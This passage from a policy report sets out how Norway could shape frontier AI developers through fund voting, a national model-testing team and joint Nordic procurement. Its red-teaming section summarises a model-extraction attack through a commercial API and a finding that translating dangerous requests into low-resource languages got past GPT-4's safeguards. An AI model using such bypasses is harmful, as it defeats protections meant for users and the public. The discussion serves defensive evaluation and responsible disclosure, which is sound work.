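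A lawsuit explains why Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 better than the oversight proposal does. Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee in a 2025 settlement with two Michigan pension funds, which had sued over its competition problems. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had an effect before the vote, because Alphabet created the committee and cited it when opposing the proposal.

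#### Why the fund is unlikely to push harder

Voting costs the fund almost nothing, but its own guidelines limit it to mild requests. It won't support a proposal that prescribes a company's strategy or detailed methods, which would rule out a demand for three more months of testing. IPE (2026) reports that the fund backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before. NBIM's *GPFG half year results 2026* (2026) describes weaker shareholder rights worldwide and half as many sustainability proposals, which leave the fund fewer opportunities to use its votes.

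The fund can't easily threaten to sell on ethical grounds either. Parliament suspended new exclusions in November 2025, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. Managers can still sell shares because of financial risk, but another investor would buy them.

The fund also has a lot of money at stake in the big AI companies. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said in August 2026 that a fall in their shares would affect the fund very much, according to Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026). This could make the fund reluctant to ask for anything that slows the companies down. But a long-term owner could also decide to ask for such things, since a serious accident with one company's model might bring down the shares of all of them. Many Norwegians would still object to the state using their pension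 savings to set AI policy.

The fund could ask each developer it holds shares in to publish a summary of what outside evaluators found and what the company changed as a result, a modest request that would fit the existing guidelines. ABC Nyheter's *Historisk børsdebut for KI-giganten Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has listed on the stock exchange, so the fund could ask the same of Anthropic if it buys shares. Developers could refuse, but a public answer would give other shareholders and regulators something to question.

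### Finding faults that developers fix for everyone

Swiss researchers have helped change how two frontier developers protect their models. In 2024, a team from ETH Zurich, Google DeepMind and other institutions showed that ordinary customers could extract part of a commercial language model through its programming interface. The team recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

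Switzerland deserves only part of the credit, since several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind. The attack also recovered only a small part of each model. But the case meets a strict test of leverage, because the companies changed their security in response to a specific finding. No law required the change, and customers everywhere benefited from it.

A small state could look for faults that the developers' own teams are likely to miss. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that translating dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Singapore, which has about as many people as Norway, later led a joint exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages. A Norwegian team could do the same in Norwegian and Northern Sami, and test models on realistic copies of Norwegian hospital or power-grid systems.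 It could work as follows:

1. The team tests a model through its public interface, or downloads it if the weights are available.
2. It repeats any successful attack to check that it works reliably, and tries it on other developers' models.
3. It reports the fault to the developer in confidence, with a deadline for a response.
4. It tests the repaired model again.
5. It publishes what it found and whether the developer fixed it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

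A team of 20 would cost about €4 million a year, excluding computing, at the EFTA Surveillance Authority's average personnel cost. Norway could build on TRUST, a national centre for trustworthy AI that the University of Oslo already hosts. TRUST or a new institute could also lend people to joint evaluations with larger institutes, perhaps giving Norway access to results that its own team could not produce alone.

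A small state's main difficulty in testing AI models is getting access to them. Anyone can test a released model, but testing one before release requires the developer's agreement, and developers have little reason to sign separate agreements with dozens of small states. They may also ban evaluators' accounts for sending too many dangerous requests. Norway could ask developers to exempt its evaluators from such bans, or work through the British institute, which already has closer relationships with developers.

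A Norwegian team has reason to specialise, because large institutes and the developers themselves employ far more evaluators, and it would otherwise mostly repeat their work. Tests in Northern Sami, for example, are relevant beyond the language's speakers, since an attacker who can't speak it can still use a translation program. €4 million is little to spend on an extra chance of finding a fault before an attacker does.

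### Buying AI together

Governments can also ask for safety information as customers. TEK Norge, which opposed special Norwegian laws, wanted the public sector to use its purchasing power more actively. It recommended that public buyers set testable acceptance criteria and give credit for good documentation and transparency when they compare bids.

EEA procurement law allows safety criteria if they concern the product being bought and treat suppliers equally. A hospital buying an AI assistant could require the safety report for the underlying model, test results in Norwegian, and notice within 24 hours of a serious incident involving that model. The hospital could not require the developer to adopt a general safety policy for all its products.

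Most public bodies buy from a software company or reseller rather than directly from a developer, so the hospital's contract would need to require the supplier to get the same promises from the developer. Otherwise, after an incident, the supplier could truthfully say that the developer had told it nothing.

Norway has roughly 900,000 public employees. Buying each of them an AI subscription at $20 a month would cost the state about $216 million a year. Even this generous estimate is less than 3% of what Anthropic will pay Nscale for computing under a contract worth $45 billion over six years, or about $7.5 billion a year. A developer would probably write a report to keep the Norwegian contract, but it would not postpone a release.

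The Nordic countries together have about 27 million people. Scaled up to that population, the same purchase would be worth around $1 billion a year, enough to get the attention of a developer's senior management. TEK Norge called for Nordic coordination in dealing with international suppliers but did not propose joint purchasing. EEA rules already let public buyers from different countries run a procurement together.

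A full joint purchase would be slow, because the five countries' agencies have different needs and existing contracts. The agencies could start with common contract terms that each adds to its next purchase. A few lawyers and engineers would need some months to draft them. Suppliers might charge more, and a small Nordic company that builds on someone else's model could struggle to get the required safety information. Buyers could therefore ask for the full safety report only when the supplier is the model's developer or a large reseller.

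Public bodies would also have to be willing to turn down a developer that rejects their terms. If only one frontier model can do what a hospital needs, doctors will press the hospital to buy it no matter what the developer refuses to disclose. Developers are more likely to accept the terms where two or three models are good enough, because one that won't report incidents could lose the contract to a competitor that will.
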